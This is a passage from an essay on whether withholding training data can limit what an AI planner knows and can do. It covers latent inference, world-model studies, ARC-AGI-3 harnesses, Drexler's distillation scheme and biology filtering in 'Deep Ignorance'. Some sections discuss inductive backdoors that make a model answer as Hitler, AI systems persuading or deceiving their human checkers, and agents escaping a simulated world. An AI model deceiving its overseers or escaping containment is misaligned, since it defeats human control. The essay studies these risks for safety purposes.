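| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. We wouldn't expect a person who failed a school science exam to invent quantum mechanics, however much they had read. Some of the questions may also assume knowledge newer than the model's text, which would lower its score. These experiments show that small models infer little from old text, but not how much a model as strong as the best ones of 2026 would infer.

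Levine and colleagues estimate that more than a trillion tokens of old text exist, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) proposed a stricter procedure for such experiments. A committee of experts would pick a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one, then give the system everything people knew before the breakthrough and nothing from afterwards.

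### Withheld facts and scattered hints

The models trained on old text had to discover something that nobody knew when the text was written. A developer who removes a fact from training data has a different problem, because the remaining data come from a world where the fact is known and has consequences.

In the delivery town, a developer might delete every statement of where the Clinic is but overlook a complaint that the trip there from the Depot takes three moves. Anyone with a map of the six corners could work out from that complaint alone that the Clinic is at the northeastern corner, because no other corner is that far from the Depot.

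Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that language models can make inferences like this without seeing the clues together. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on statements of the distance between known cities and a city identified only by a code number, with each statement as a separate example. Afterwards the models could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what country it was in. The prompt contained no clues, and the models did not reason in writing before they answered.

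The team found the same ability with other kinds of scattered evidence. Models trained only on individual coin flips could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unknown function could write its definition. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

This evidence is less useful to a developer who wants to withhold facts, because the models had already read about Paris many thousands of times. The new training data left out only the link between the city and a code number. Removing a topic from all the training data would also remove the knowledge that made this inference possible.

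In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. Models that had to answer without writing out their reasoning could not combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. A model therefore seems to use a new fact much more easily when that fact connects to something it already knows well.

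When the connection exists, a few hints can be enough to change how a model behaves. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model on 90 harmless personal details, such as a fondness for Wagner's music, that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. No single detail identifies him, so a filter that checks each document separately would have passed all 90. After training, the model began to answer as Hitler and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

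### Orbits without Newton's law

In these experiments, the models inferred what the hints implied. But models can also fail to infer what their data imply, even when they predict an enormous amount of it almost perfectly.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost exact on solar systems that were not in its training data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton then explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, under which the force on a planet is proportional to its mass times the sun's mass, divided by the square of the distance between them. The team wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law or, like Kepler, could predict orbits without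 it.

Researchers gave a trained model a little more training to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the positions in our solar system. Its predictions elsewhere were poor. They then trained it on forces from about 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fit its predictions. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got a different formula each time. Three of the five formulas did not include the distance between the planet and the sun. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and speeds, so the data and the search do not explain the model's failure.

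They also gave a small version of the task to three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the strength at the others. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor, even though Newton's law was certainly in the training data of all three models. These models were weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the result may be out of date.

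An experiment with the board game Othello suggests why prediction can succeed without understanding. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move in recorded games, and nearly all of the predicted moves were legal. When the team trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had learned as much about the board as their training task required, just as the orbit network had learned enough to continue a path.

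This could matter for a planner that has to predict, for example, what happens if a rocket engine pushes a small planet. A model of forces can add the push to the other forces on the planet, but a model that only continues familiar curves can't account for the push. The orbit network's data contained the law a planner would need, but the network did not learn it in a form that carried over to a new question.

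Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the learning procedure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels and started training with no information about which labels were neighbors. Distances are hard to compute from such labels. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added a little random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from its own small errors.

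With these two changes, the network predicted better but still learned Kepler's description. When it could see 100 past positions, the team could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal signals almost exactly, and the force less well. They then limited it to two positions, which are all that Newton's law needs because two positions give the planet's place and speed. The team could now read the force almost exactly and the ellipse less well, even though the training data came from the same simulated orbits.

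The result is limited because the network may not use the force that researchers read from its signals, and the researchers knew in advance which quantities to look for. They also expected, but did not test, that the Newtonian version would handle unfamiliar situations better. The version with Kepler's ellipses, which saw more positions, was more accurate over long predictions, so a developer who selected networks by accuracy would have chosen it.

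Even so, the two studies together show that it is hard to infer a planner's limits from its data. One network did not learn the law, but it did after a small change in design. Testing only the first network would have misled a developer, as would testing only LeWorldModel on Avoid-T.

### The jump to new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction. The paper takes this division of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Suppose the delivery robot finds the same crossing closed at noon three Tuesdays in a row. Concluding that it is always closed on Tuesdays at noon is induction. Predicting from this rule that it will be closed next Tuesday at noon is deduction. Guessing that a weekly street market blocks the crossing is abduction,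 the invention of an explanation.

Zahavy's main case is general relativity. When Einstein began work on it, experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally, and Newton's laws were extremely accurate. The one known discrepancy was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Zahavy thinks it would have proposed an extra planet rather than a new theory of space and time.

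Yudkowsky and Zahavy draw different lessons from how little data Einstein had. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind can find deep laws from little evidence. Zahavy concludes that finding them requires something other than learning from data, which he believes Einstein supplied by imagining physical sensations such as falling. Both could be right if machines can acquire whatever ability Einstein used. Einstein also began with two centuries of accumulated physics, which an isolated mind watching an apple would not have.

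Zahavy writes that a modern language model, given Einstein's starting assumptions, could plausibly derive general relativity. It might also find the mistaken assumption that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. He argues that language models fall short only at the first step, getting from experience to the starting assumptions, and he expects systems that simulate the physical world to be able to take that step.

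Others have disputed his account of what is missing. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, studied how Max Planck explained the radiation from hot objects in 1900 by assuming that energy comes in discrete amounts. They agree that neither induction nor deduction could have produced the assumption. But they think the missing ingredient is a mechanism that gives errors consequences serious enough to force a system to revise its beliefs, and that physical sensation may not be essential. They also cite two other replies, by Zheng-Xin and Farmer, which point to ways of reaching general relativity without imagined sensations.

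All of this is argument from a few historical episodes, which can't show what a machine is unable to do. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong (2026)* tries to measure the jump by splitting it into four steps and testing the first two, in which a model has to give up its usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out and then find a correct one. Several models could do this, but they were given the conditions, and in Einstein's case thinking of the conditions was the hard part.

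Some direct evidence also counts against Zahavy. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that the AI system Co-Scientist has proposed scientific hypotheses, and that laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from them. The hypotheses fell within existing fields and were not new theories of space and time. Still, most plans that would worry a developer need only an ordinary hypothesis about how something works, so this smaller ability matters more for control than whether a model could match Einstein.

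### Mathematics and the need for observation

The clearest cases of AI going beyond what people knew come from mathematics. One concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with unit spacing give 12 such pairs. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that specially scaled grids give somewhat more pairs when there are many points, and he conjectured that no arrangement gives many more than that. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. The news site The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

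The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers on the orbit study, called the result a real conceptual advance, according to Zhang. In his view, the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than finding the answer by brute force. He added that it still combined ideas from the existing mathematical literature, unlike Einstein's leap between things that seemed unrelated.

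Zahavy treats proof as deduction, so the Erdős result could count as a success he predicted. But deduction describes checking the proof better than discovering it. A mathematician can use the rules of logic to check whether each step is valid, but not to decide which arrangement of points to try. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity (2026)* argues that induction, deduction and abduction cannot by themselves explain where new mathematical content comes from. If so, the Erdős result is at least partial evidence that a model can produce some of that content.

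Mathematics has two advantages over physics here. First, it needs no new observation. The definitions of points and distances determine how many pairs are possible, and the model had read them. Finding out how strong gravity is, or which crossings are open, takes observation. Second, a system can check its own attempts. A wrong proof contains a wrong step, which a careful reader or a proof-checking program can find, so a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. AlphaGo Zero also had both advantages.

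In the orbit experiment, the simulated orbits contained enough information to find Newton's law, but the network missed it. Its training rewarded accurate predictions of the next position and gave no signal that a different description would be more useful. The old-text models also had what they needed to write simple Python programs, but wrote only the shortest ones. So an answer that follows from the data can be found, but whether a particular model finds it depends on its ability and on whether it can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

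A developer therefore has different reasons for caution about each kind of gap. If the missing knowledge is derivable, such as a mathematical method or an algorithm, withholding it delays a weak model but may do little against a strong one. The Erdős result shows that a model can now find things that no text contained. If the knowledge is contingent and leaves no traces in the rest of the data, such as a random password, reasoning cannot recover it. A password of eight random characters from a standard keyboard has more than six quadrillion possibilities, and reading everything else in the world would not improve a model's guess.

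Most knowledge about the physical world lies somewhere between these cases, and a system can acquire it once it can make its own observations. Zhang reports that research teams are already building automated laboratories in which an AI system chooses the experiments, robots carry them out, and the system forms its next hypothesis from the results. Such a system can run an experiment to get an observation missing from its training data.

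## Planning and learning skills that carry over to new domains

A system needs to plan in order to choose a useful experiment, and it needs to learn from the result. Engineers wrote MuZero's search routine and training algorithm by hand, but a language model acquires much of its skill at planning and learning during training. If these skills carry over to a new domain, a developer who withholds data on that domain withholds only part of what the model needs there.

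### From puzzles to mathematics

Several research teams have trained language models on games or logic puzzles and then tested them on mathematics. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would be true. So Zoey is the knave and Oliver is the knight. A program can generate any number of these puzzles and check the answers.

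The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters. The training rewarded correct answers and reasoning set out in a fixed format. The model's average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-character puzzles, which the training did not include, it rose from 1% to 67%.

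The trained model scored 38% higher than the original on the AMC and 125% higher on the harder AIME, both American school mathematics competitions. These are relative gains. Going from four correct answers in 100 to nine is also a 125% improvement, so the trained model may still get most AIME problems wrong.

Qwen2.5 had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and knights-and-knaves puzzles involve no algebra or geometry. Training on the puzzles changed how it worked through problems. Its average answer grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and it began to check its steps and explore alternatives, although no training example showed it how. Comparing possible lines of argument and dropping the ones that fail is close to what a planner does.

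Other puzzles have helped much less. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), a model scored 44.5% on a set of mathematics tests before puzzle training. Six of the seven puzzle types raised the score, by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. The most helpful single type was nonograms, in which the player fills in a grid from number clues. Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house, lowered the score by 0.6 points, perhaps because methods for working out positions don't help in mathematics. Differences this small may partly be noise, but training on all seven types together produced the highest score.

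How a model trains on a game also matters. In *SPIRAL* (2025), a model played tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against itself. It then did better on all eight reasoning tests than a model that had learned by imitating expert play. Researchers compared 290 of its games with 46,792 of its mathematics solutions to see which habits of reasoning had carried over. Working through cases one at a time was about equally common in both (72% and 71%). Calculating expected values, which is useful in poker, was much more common in the games (78%) than in mathematics (28%). Many mathematics problems don't call for expected values, so the difference may not be a failure to transfer.

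*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text on 36,000 examples from each of two games. In Snake, the model steered a snake toward apples on a ten-by-ten board while avoiding a rival. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and decided whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model improved on three tests of mathematics with pictures, by more on average than MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics problems. Snake helped most with questions about coordinates, and Rotation with questions about angles and lengths.

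The training prompts did contain some mathematics. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote instructions for Snake, such as finding the nearest apple by counting horizontal and vertical steps, and the design of the prompts was critical to the gains.

The same model also played seven Atari games that were new to it. It scored 2,251 points in total, against 1,253 for the original model, but 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. It did no better than the original in Pong, and its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0. Snake looks more like Breakout than geometry does, but training on Snake helped the model with geometry and not with Breakout. So developers can't rely on the subject of the training data to predict what a model will learn from it.

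In all these studies the models had learned mathematics before they saw a puzzle, so the results do not show that puzzles can teach mathematics to a model that has never read any. The results fit a simpler explanation, which the delivery robot can illustrate. Suppose the robot were a neural network that had learned in the first town to multiply the chances along each route and compare the products. It could use that skill in the second town as soon as it had that town's table. Step 3 of the five-step argument underestimates such a planner, because its planning skill also carries over.

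### Learning how to learn

A network can also learn how to learn. Suppose an engineer generates a huge number of imaginary towns, each with its own crossings. The network reads a short log from one town, predicts whether the next attempt at a crossing will succeed, and then does the same for another town. Memorizing one town doesn't help with the next, so the network can reduce its errors only by getting better at learning from logs. After training ends and the weights are fixed, it can still learn about a new town from that town's log. Learning a task or fact from run-time information, without any change to the weights, is called *in-context learning*. Language models do it too, since the next piece of text often depends on facts from earlier in the same document.

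The best prediction the network could make has an exact form. If *D* is the log, *x* the crossing and *y* the outcome, it is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid D)\, p(y \mid x, \tau)$$

where *τ* is a possible town and *p(τ | D)* is how likely that town is, given the log. This is a weighted mixture like the one in Hutter's AIXI, except that the starting weights come from the towns that the engineer generated.

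If the chance that a crossing is open is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the imaginary towns, the best prediction for a crossing that was open in *k* of *n* trials is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A crossing that was open on its only trial gets 2/3, while the counting table gives it 1. On the road with eleven crossings, the main crossing, open in 90 of 100 trials, gets 91/102, or 0.89. A planner that uses these predictions takes the main crossing, while the planner with the counting table almost always chose a worse one. The network has learned from the imaginary towns to be roughly as cautious as pessimistic planning, which adds caution by a formula.

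But if every crossing in the imaginary towns is either always open or always closed, the best prediction after one success is a 100% chance that the crossing will be open next time. A real crossing that opens half the time soon produces a log that no training town could have produced, and the training doesn't determine what the network will predict from it. So learned learning also depends on what the training covers, but here the training has to cover whole towns rather than single moves.

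In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how varied a network's training must be for it to solve new problems. They trained networks to work out a linear equation from a few examples of its inputs and outputs. Networks trained on few equations treated each new problem as though the answer had to be one of those equations. Once the number of training equations passed a certain threshold, networks solved new ones about as well as the best standard method.

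The same approach works on real data. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a network that predicts missing entries in tables, such as the unknown diagnoses of some patients in a table of medical measurements. TabPFN trained on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each one, a program drew a random diagram of causes and effects, calculated every column from the columns that cause it, and added noise.

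Given a real table, TabPFN reads the complete rows and fills in the missing entries without further training. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods tuned for four hours.

More varied training tables probably helped TabPFN handle a wider range of real data. The first version, from 2022, worked best on tables with only numbers and no missing values. For the 2025 version, the team generated training tables with categories, missing values and irrelevant columns, and the network handled all of these well in real data. The team also redesigned the network, so variety is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

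A developer would have trouble judging TabPFN by its training data. None of the 100 million tables it was trained on contain information about medicine, yet the network can predict diagnoses when given a table of patients. It still needs data about those patients, but it receives that data when it is used, after training.

DeepMind researchers applied the idea to the training algorithm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people design the rule that turns an agent's experience into changes in its network. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a second network does this job. It takes in the agent's predictions and the rewards that followed, and outputs targets for the agent to train toward. The team ran many agents in different games and adjusted the second network so that the agents collected more reward.

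The learning rule discovered using 57 Atari games beat the best human-designed rules, including MuZero's, on those games. It also beat them on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used to discover it. Rules discovered using more Atari games did better on ProcGen. A rule discovered using simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari.

Unlike TabPFN, this rule does not make a system competent in a new game straight away. Each agent still starts from nothing and needs millions of frames of play. So the case fits step 3 well, because a learning procedure carries over. But that procedure was itself learned from data on other games.

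### Driving into the missing district

If nothing keeps the delivery robot out of the eastern district, it can fill the ten gaps in its log by driving there. It goes from the Depot to the Bakery and then east to the Market. There it tries south and east, which are edges of town, and goes north to the Clinic. At the Clinic it tries north and east, then drives west to the School and back. It then returns south to the Market and west to the Bakery. If every crossing is open, the trip takes eleven moves and covers all ten missing pairs. The robot has then learned enough to plan a trip to the Clinic, although the operator left out 100 log entries.

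A system with fixed weights can learn in a new domain as long as it can keep notes. A language model that controls a robot could write down the result of each move and plan from the notes, and no developer would need to run the learning procedure again.

The AI researcher François Chollet (2026) introduced a benchmark for this ability, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that an agent receives a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a set of legal actions at each step. The agent has to discover what the cells represent, what the actions do and what counts as winning. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and rely only on basic notions such as objects and shapes.

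The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the median for people who completed it, so it measures how much experience the agent needs. An agent gets 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human median. People can solve all the games, but few are that efficient on every level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

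In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. That spring the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark, reviewed 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists "True Local Effect, False World Model" as one of three common failures, in which the models correctly identified what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

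By November the leading systems had nearly perfect scores. The first column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the second from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| System | ARC Prize's main list | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 100% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 99.1% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 97.5% | 49.8% |

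A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The harness then in use discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record reached 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with the same weights and a sixth as much output.

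Besides remembering more, the best systems build explicit models of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, how they interacted and which actions had to happen in what order. Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

In a separate setup, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program that found routes, then one with the rules of combat, then one that modeled the moving patrols. Another program checked its predictions against what happened. Unlike MuZero, Astra wrote both the model and the search routine while playing.

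Other developers have built harnesses that make a model work this way. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes one called baseline1, in which the model writes each game's rules as a Python program, verifies the program, and plans with it. It scored 99% on the public games for $400. Zeng and colleagues' own harness, Schema, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same games from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing the model's weights. Some of the gain came from rerunning the games it did badly on with a higher reasoning setting and keeping the better score.

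Small models can do this too, up to a point. A competition that ended in December 2026 required solutions that anyone can run offline, and Faisal reports that the winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The team won an earlier prize with an entry that used a small open model to play by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize. But several cheaper models in ARC Prize's main list still do very badly. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78% on the static puzzles of the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, but 5.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3.

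These results are limited as evidence about exploration in general. The games are deterministic, so one trial shows what an action does in a given situation, whereas the delivery robot would need about 100 trials of the crossing north of the Bakery to estimate to within 0.1 the probability that it is open. A mistake in a game only uses up extra actions, whereas one wrong choice in Hutter's HeavenHell example is permanent. Although the scored games are hidden, developers may have trained their models on games like the public ones. Those models would still have learned how to learn, but it would be unclear how well the skill works in environments that look nothing like a game.

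### Red cars and blue cars

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because every algorithm for driving red cars also works for blue ones. The example illustrated his broader view that the algorithms training finds most easily for the problems developers want an AI to solve will also work on problems they would rather it could not solve.

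Taken literally, the example is wrong, because it is easy to build a robot that can drive only when it is red. If the operator paints the robot red and the learning procedure keeps a separate counting table for each color, the robot will have no entries to use once someone repaints it blue. But this procedure would need twice as much data to learn to drive in both colors as one that ignored color. Yudkowsky's claim is about the procedures that do best in such comparisons.

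Trained networks are sometimes closer to the separate tables than Yudkowsky suggests. The success rate of LeWorldModel, the block-pushing model, fell by more than half when the background changed color. Training on Snake did not improve play at Pong, and training on zebra puzzles did not improve mathematics. These were small models, however, and the trend supports Yudkowsky's view. In eight months the best systems went from almost no success in unfamiliar games to playing them more efficiently than the typical person. Working through cases is useful in both poker and algebra, so a model that learns to do it in one will probably do it in the other, whether or not its developer wants that.

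The example works partly because a blue car behaves exactly like a red one, so the red-car data contain everything a driver needs. In a new city, the driver also needs a new map, as the robot did in the second town. The puzzle studies show only that skill carries over, because the models already had the mathematical knowledge. TabPFN and the ARC-AGI-3 agents handled new domains, but only because TabPFN had a table to read and the agents had a game to play.

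So the claim is well supported for skills and poorly supported for contingent knowledge. Whether withholding data can prevent a harmful ability depends on whether that ability needs facts that the harmless ones don't, and the deliveries of stolen goods needed none. If such facts exist and can't be inferred from the remaining data, the system will lack them until it can look them up or observe them.

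### Data seen after training

In the five-step argument, "the data" means the training set. For a system that can learn while it works, the phrase has to include everything the system has taken in by the time it makes a decision, such as prompts, documents, tool results, and observations from its own actions. It also has to include training data from unrelated domains, which may have taught the system how to reason or learn. For example, TabPFN can predict a diagnosis partly because it was trained on 100 million artificial tables.

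A measurement of the training data, such as the coverage coefficient, can quickly go out of date. For a trip from the Depot to the Clinic, the robot's incomplete log had an infinite coefficient. After the eleven-move tour, the log has 151 entries, including one for each of the two moves that were missing from the route. The coefficient is now (1/3) / (1/151), or about 50, compared with 8 for the full log. The robot's reach has grown from 12 trips to 30, though it now relies on single trials for the eastern streets.

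A developer can calculate the first number before releasing the robot. The second depends on whether the robot can enter the district, whether it keeps its notes, and whether anyone gives it a map. To work out the planner's limits from its data, the developer would have to know what the robot could come to observe and how few observations it would need. Astra's results suggest that the second number can be small, about half of what a person needs in a simple game. The estimate would also have to allow for the robot's skill at exploring, which the training log for one town doesn't measure.

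## Restricting what a system is trained on

A developer can decide what a system knows at the start, even if the system can learn while it works. Researchers proposed ways to do this years before anyone could test them on a capable language model. In recent trials, researchers removed a subject from a model's training data and measured what the model could still do. In two trials, the model's scores on the subject fell to about the level of guessing, and in a third, the model kept most of its ability.

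### Drexler's distilled learner

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) assumed that AI systems can rapidly improve themselves, that nobody understands their inner workings or knows how to control them, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use them. He wanted a way to get useful work out of such systems in the meantime.

His first step is compression. He assumes that a capable system can rewrite an AI system to make it smarter. The operator instead tells the capable system to make the AI system as small as possible, measured by minimum description length (MDL), while it still passes a broad range of tests, each taken after studying suitable teaching material. The smallest system that passes has to be good at learning, but it gains nothing from knowing the material beforehand.

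If the tests covered many towns, a compressed delivery robot would keep the short code for counting log entries and comparing routes, but not the table of any one town's streets.

Drexler expected vocabulary, history and most of biology to disappear in the same way, because they take up a lot of space and are easy to teach later. This knowledge is contingent, so the learner could not know whether its dictionary should be Chinese or English without being told. Drexler thought any knowledge the learner had to keep would come from the formal sciences, such as mathematics, logic and computer science.

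Compression should also remove plans for acting in the outside world, because a specific plan contains many facts that the learning tests don't require. A hostile system might hide a plan inside parts that the tests do require. Drexler replied that compression could produce simpler parts that do the same job, and that discarding a needlessly complex structure doesn't require understanding it. He also assumed that developers could start from an early version of the system that had no reason or ability to resist.

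In the second step, "knowledge metering", the operator controls and records all the data given to the compressed learner. In the third step, the operator trains separate copies as narrow specialists. One might prove theorems, and another might design hypersonic aircraft, which requires knowledge of structures, heat and airflow but not of politics. A second round of compression can then remove whatever a copy doesn't need for its specialty, including the ability to learn.

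The last step limits what the specialist learns from its tasks, since a long series of engineering orders could reveal a lot about the customers. The operator restarts the specialist from the same saved copy, or checkpoint, for each task, so it carries nothing over from earlier ones. If some memory is useful, the operator can keep a catalog of finished designs or proved theorems.

Restarting prevents a system from carrying what it learns in one task into the next, but the system can still learn within a task, so the protection depends on keeping tasks short. The delivery robot forgets any eastern streets it has seen if the operator resets it after every trip. But a single task long enough for the eleven-move tour would still let it map the district and then plan a trip to the Clinic.

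Drexler had doubts about the scheme, because a developer has to consider what a specialist could infer as well as what it has read. He thought this "may be extraordinarily hard to judge" for everyday knowledge of the world. He also asked which safeguards fail independently. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time if their failures are independent. But if a specialist can infer a forbidden fact from a single task, metering and restarting fail together.

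Drexler's other main worry was that people will want to combine specialists, since each usually solves only part of a problem. He sketched an engineering system in which one program talks with the user, another turns the conversation into a technical specification, and others propose, test and catalog designs. Only the programs that deal with the user need human language. But safe programs can form a dangerous system when combined, and Drexler wrote that his techniques could not ensure safety by themselves. He also noted that circuit design and strategic planning use reasoning that lies on one continuum. A specialist would therefore keep its consequentialist capability, and the scheme would limit only where it could apply that capability.

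Developers of large language models have instead mostly trained a single system on as much text as they can get. TabPFN, which was trained on artificial tables to make predictions about real ones, is closer to what Drexler had in mind.

### Keeping out people or the outside world

Later proposals were more specific about what a system should not learn. In 2019 the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave reasons to avoid building systems that model humans. In one of their examples, a system designs a city's transit network and people check the design. If the system has no model of people, a design that persuades the checkers is probably a good one. If it has such a model, the design may persuade them because the system has learned what people approve of.

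Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, described "STEM AI" in 2020. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect the network to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model would be less able to deceive people, but also of little use for work that depends on understanding them.

In 2022 Jake Cannell, a writer on AI, proposed training agents inside a simulated world that contains no information about the real one. Developers could then watch, with little risk, how the agents treat one another, because an agent that doesn't know about computers has no reason to suspect there is an outside world to escape to.

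These proposals are hard to apply to language models. People wrote nearly all of the text these models learn from, and much of it is about people, so a filter that removed every clue to human psychology would leave very little. The proposals suit systems that learn from formal proofs, physical measurements or simulations. Filtering a language model's training data is more practical when the subject being removed takes up a small part of the text.

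### Removing weapons-related biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a language model from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, which was unfiltered for one model and filtered for the others.

The filter flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which another language model had drawn from 24,453 documents on the subject. The stricter version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small network checked the flagged documents from the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, so only 4.96% were removed there. That network used less than 1% as much computation as training.

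The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions written by experts. The answers overlap with dangerous knowledge but are not dangerous themselves. Guessing among the four options scores 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore removed questions that other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For a harder test of 1,076 questions, they had the model rate each answer without seeing the other options.

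The team had trained the unfiltered model until it scored 50% on the original questions. On the harder test, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained network's internal response to a chosen topic. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

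For models that anyone can download, resistance to retraining matters more. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards, added after the main training, generally failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text left their scores unchanged. The team acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much computation, but expected good data to be the greater obstacle, since WMDP had cost more than $200,000 to make.

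The filtered models could still use facts they received at run time. The team wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on them with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, though the combination did not hold up in all of the team's tests.

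This is direct evidence against the last step of the five-step argument, that whoever controls the training data can bound the planner. The filtered models lacked certain facts but could still read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues noted that this can be useful when a company runs the model itself, because the company could give only trusted users access to a database on the withheld subject.

The team also tried teaching the models false information about the subject. This worked no better than filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models still learned what answers to biology questions tend to look like.

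Filtering has also worked less well for behavior than for facts. Other researchers had found that removing toxic and harmful text from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge because it comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere.

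### Filtering single words

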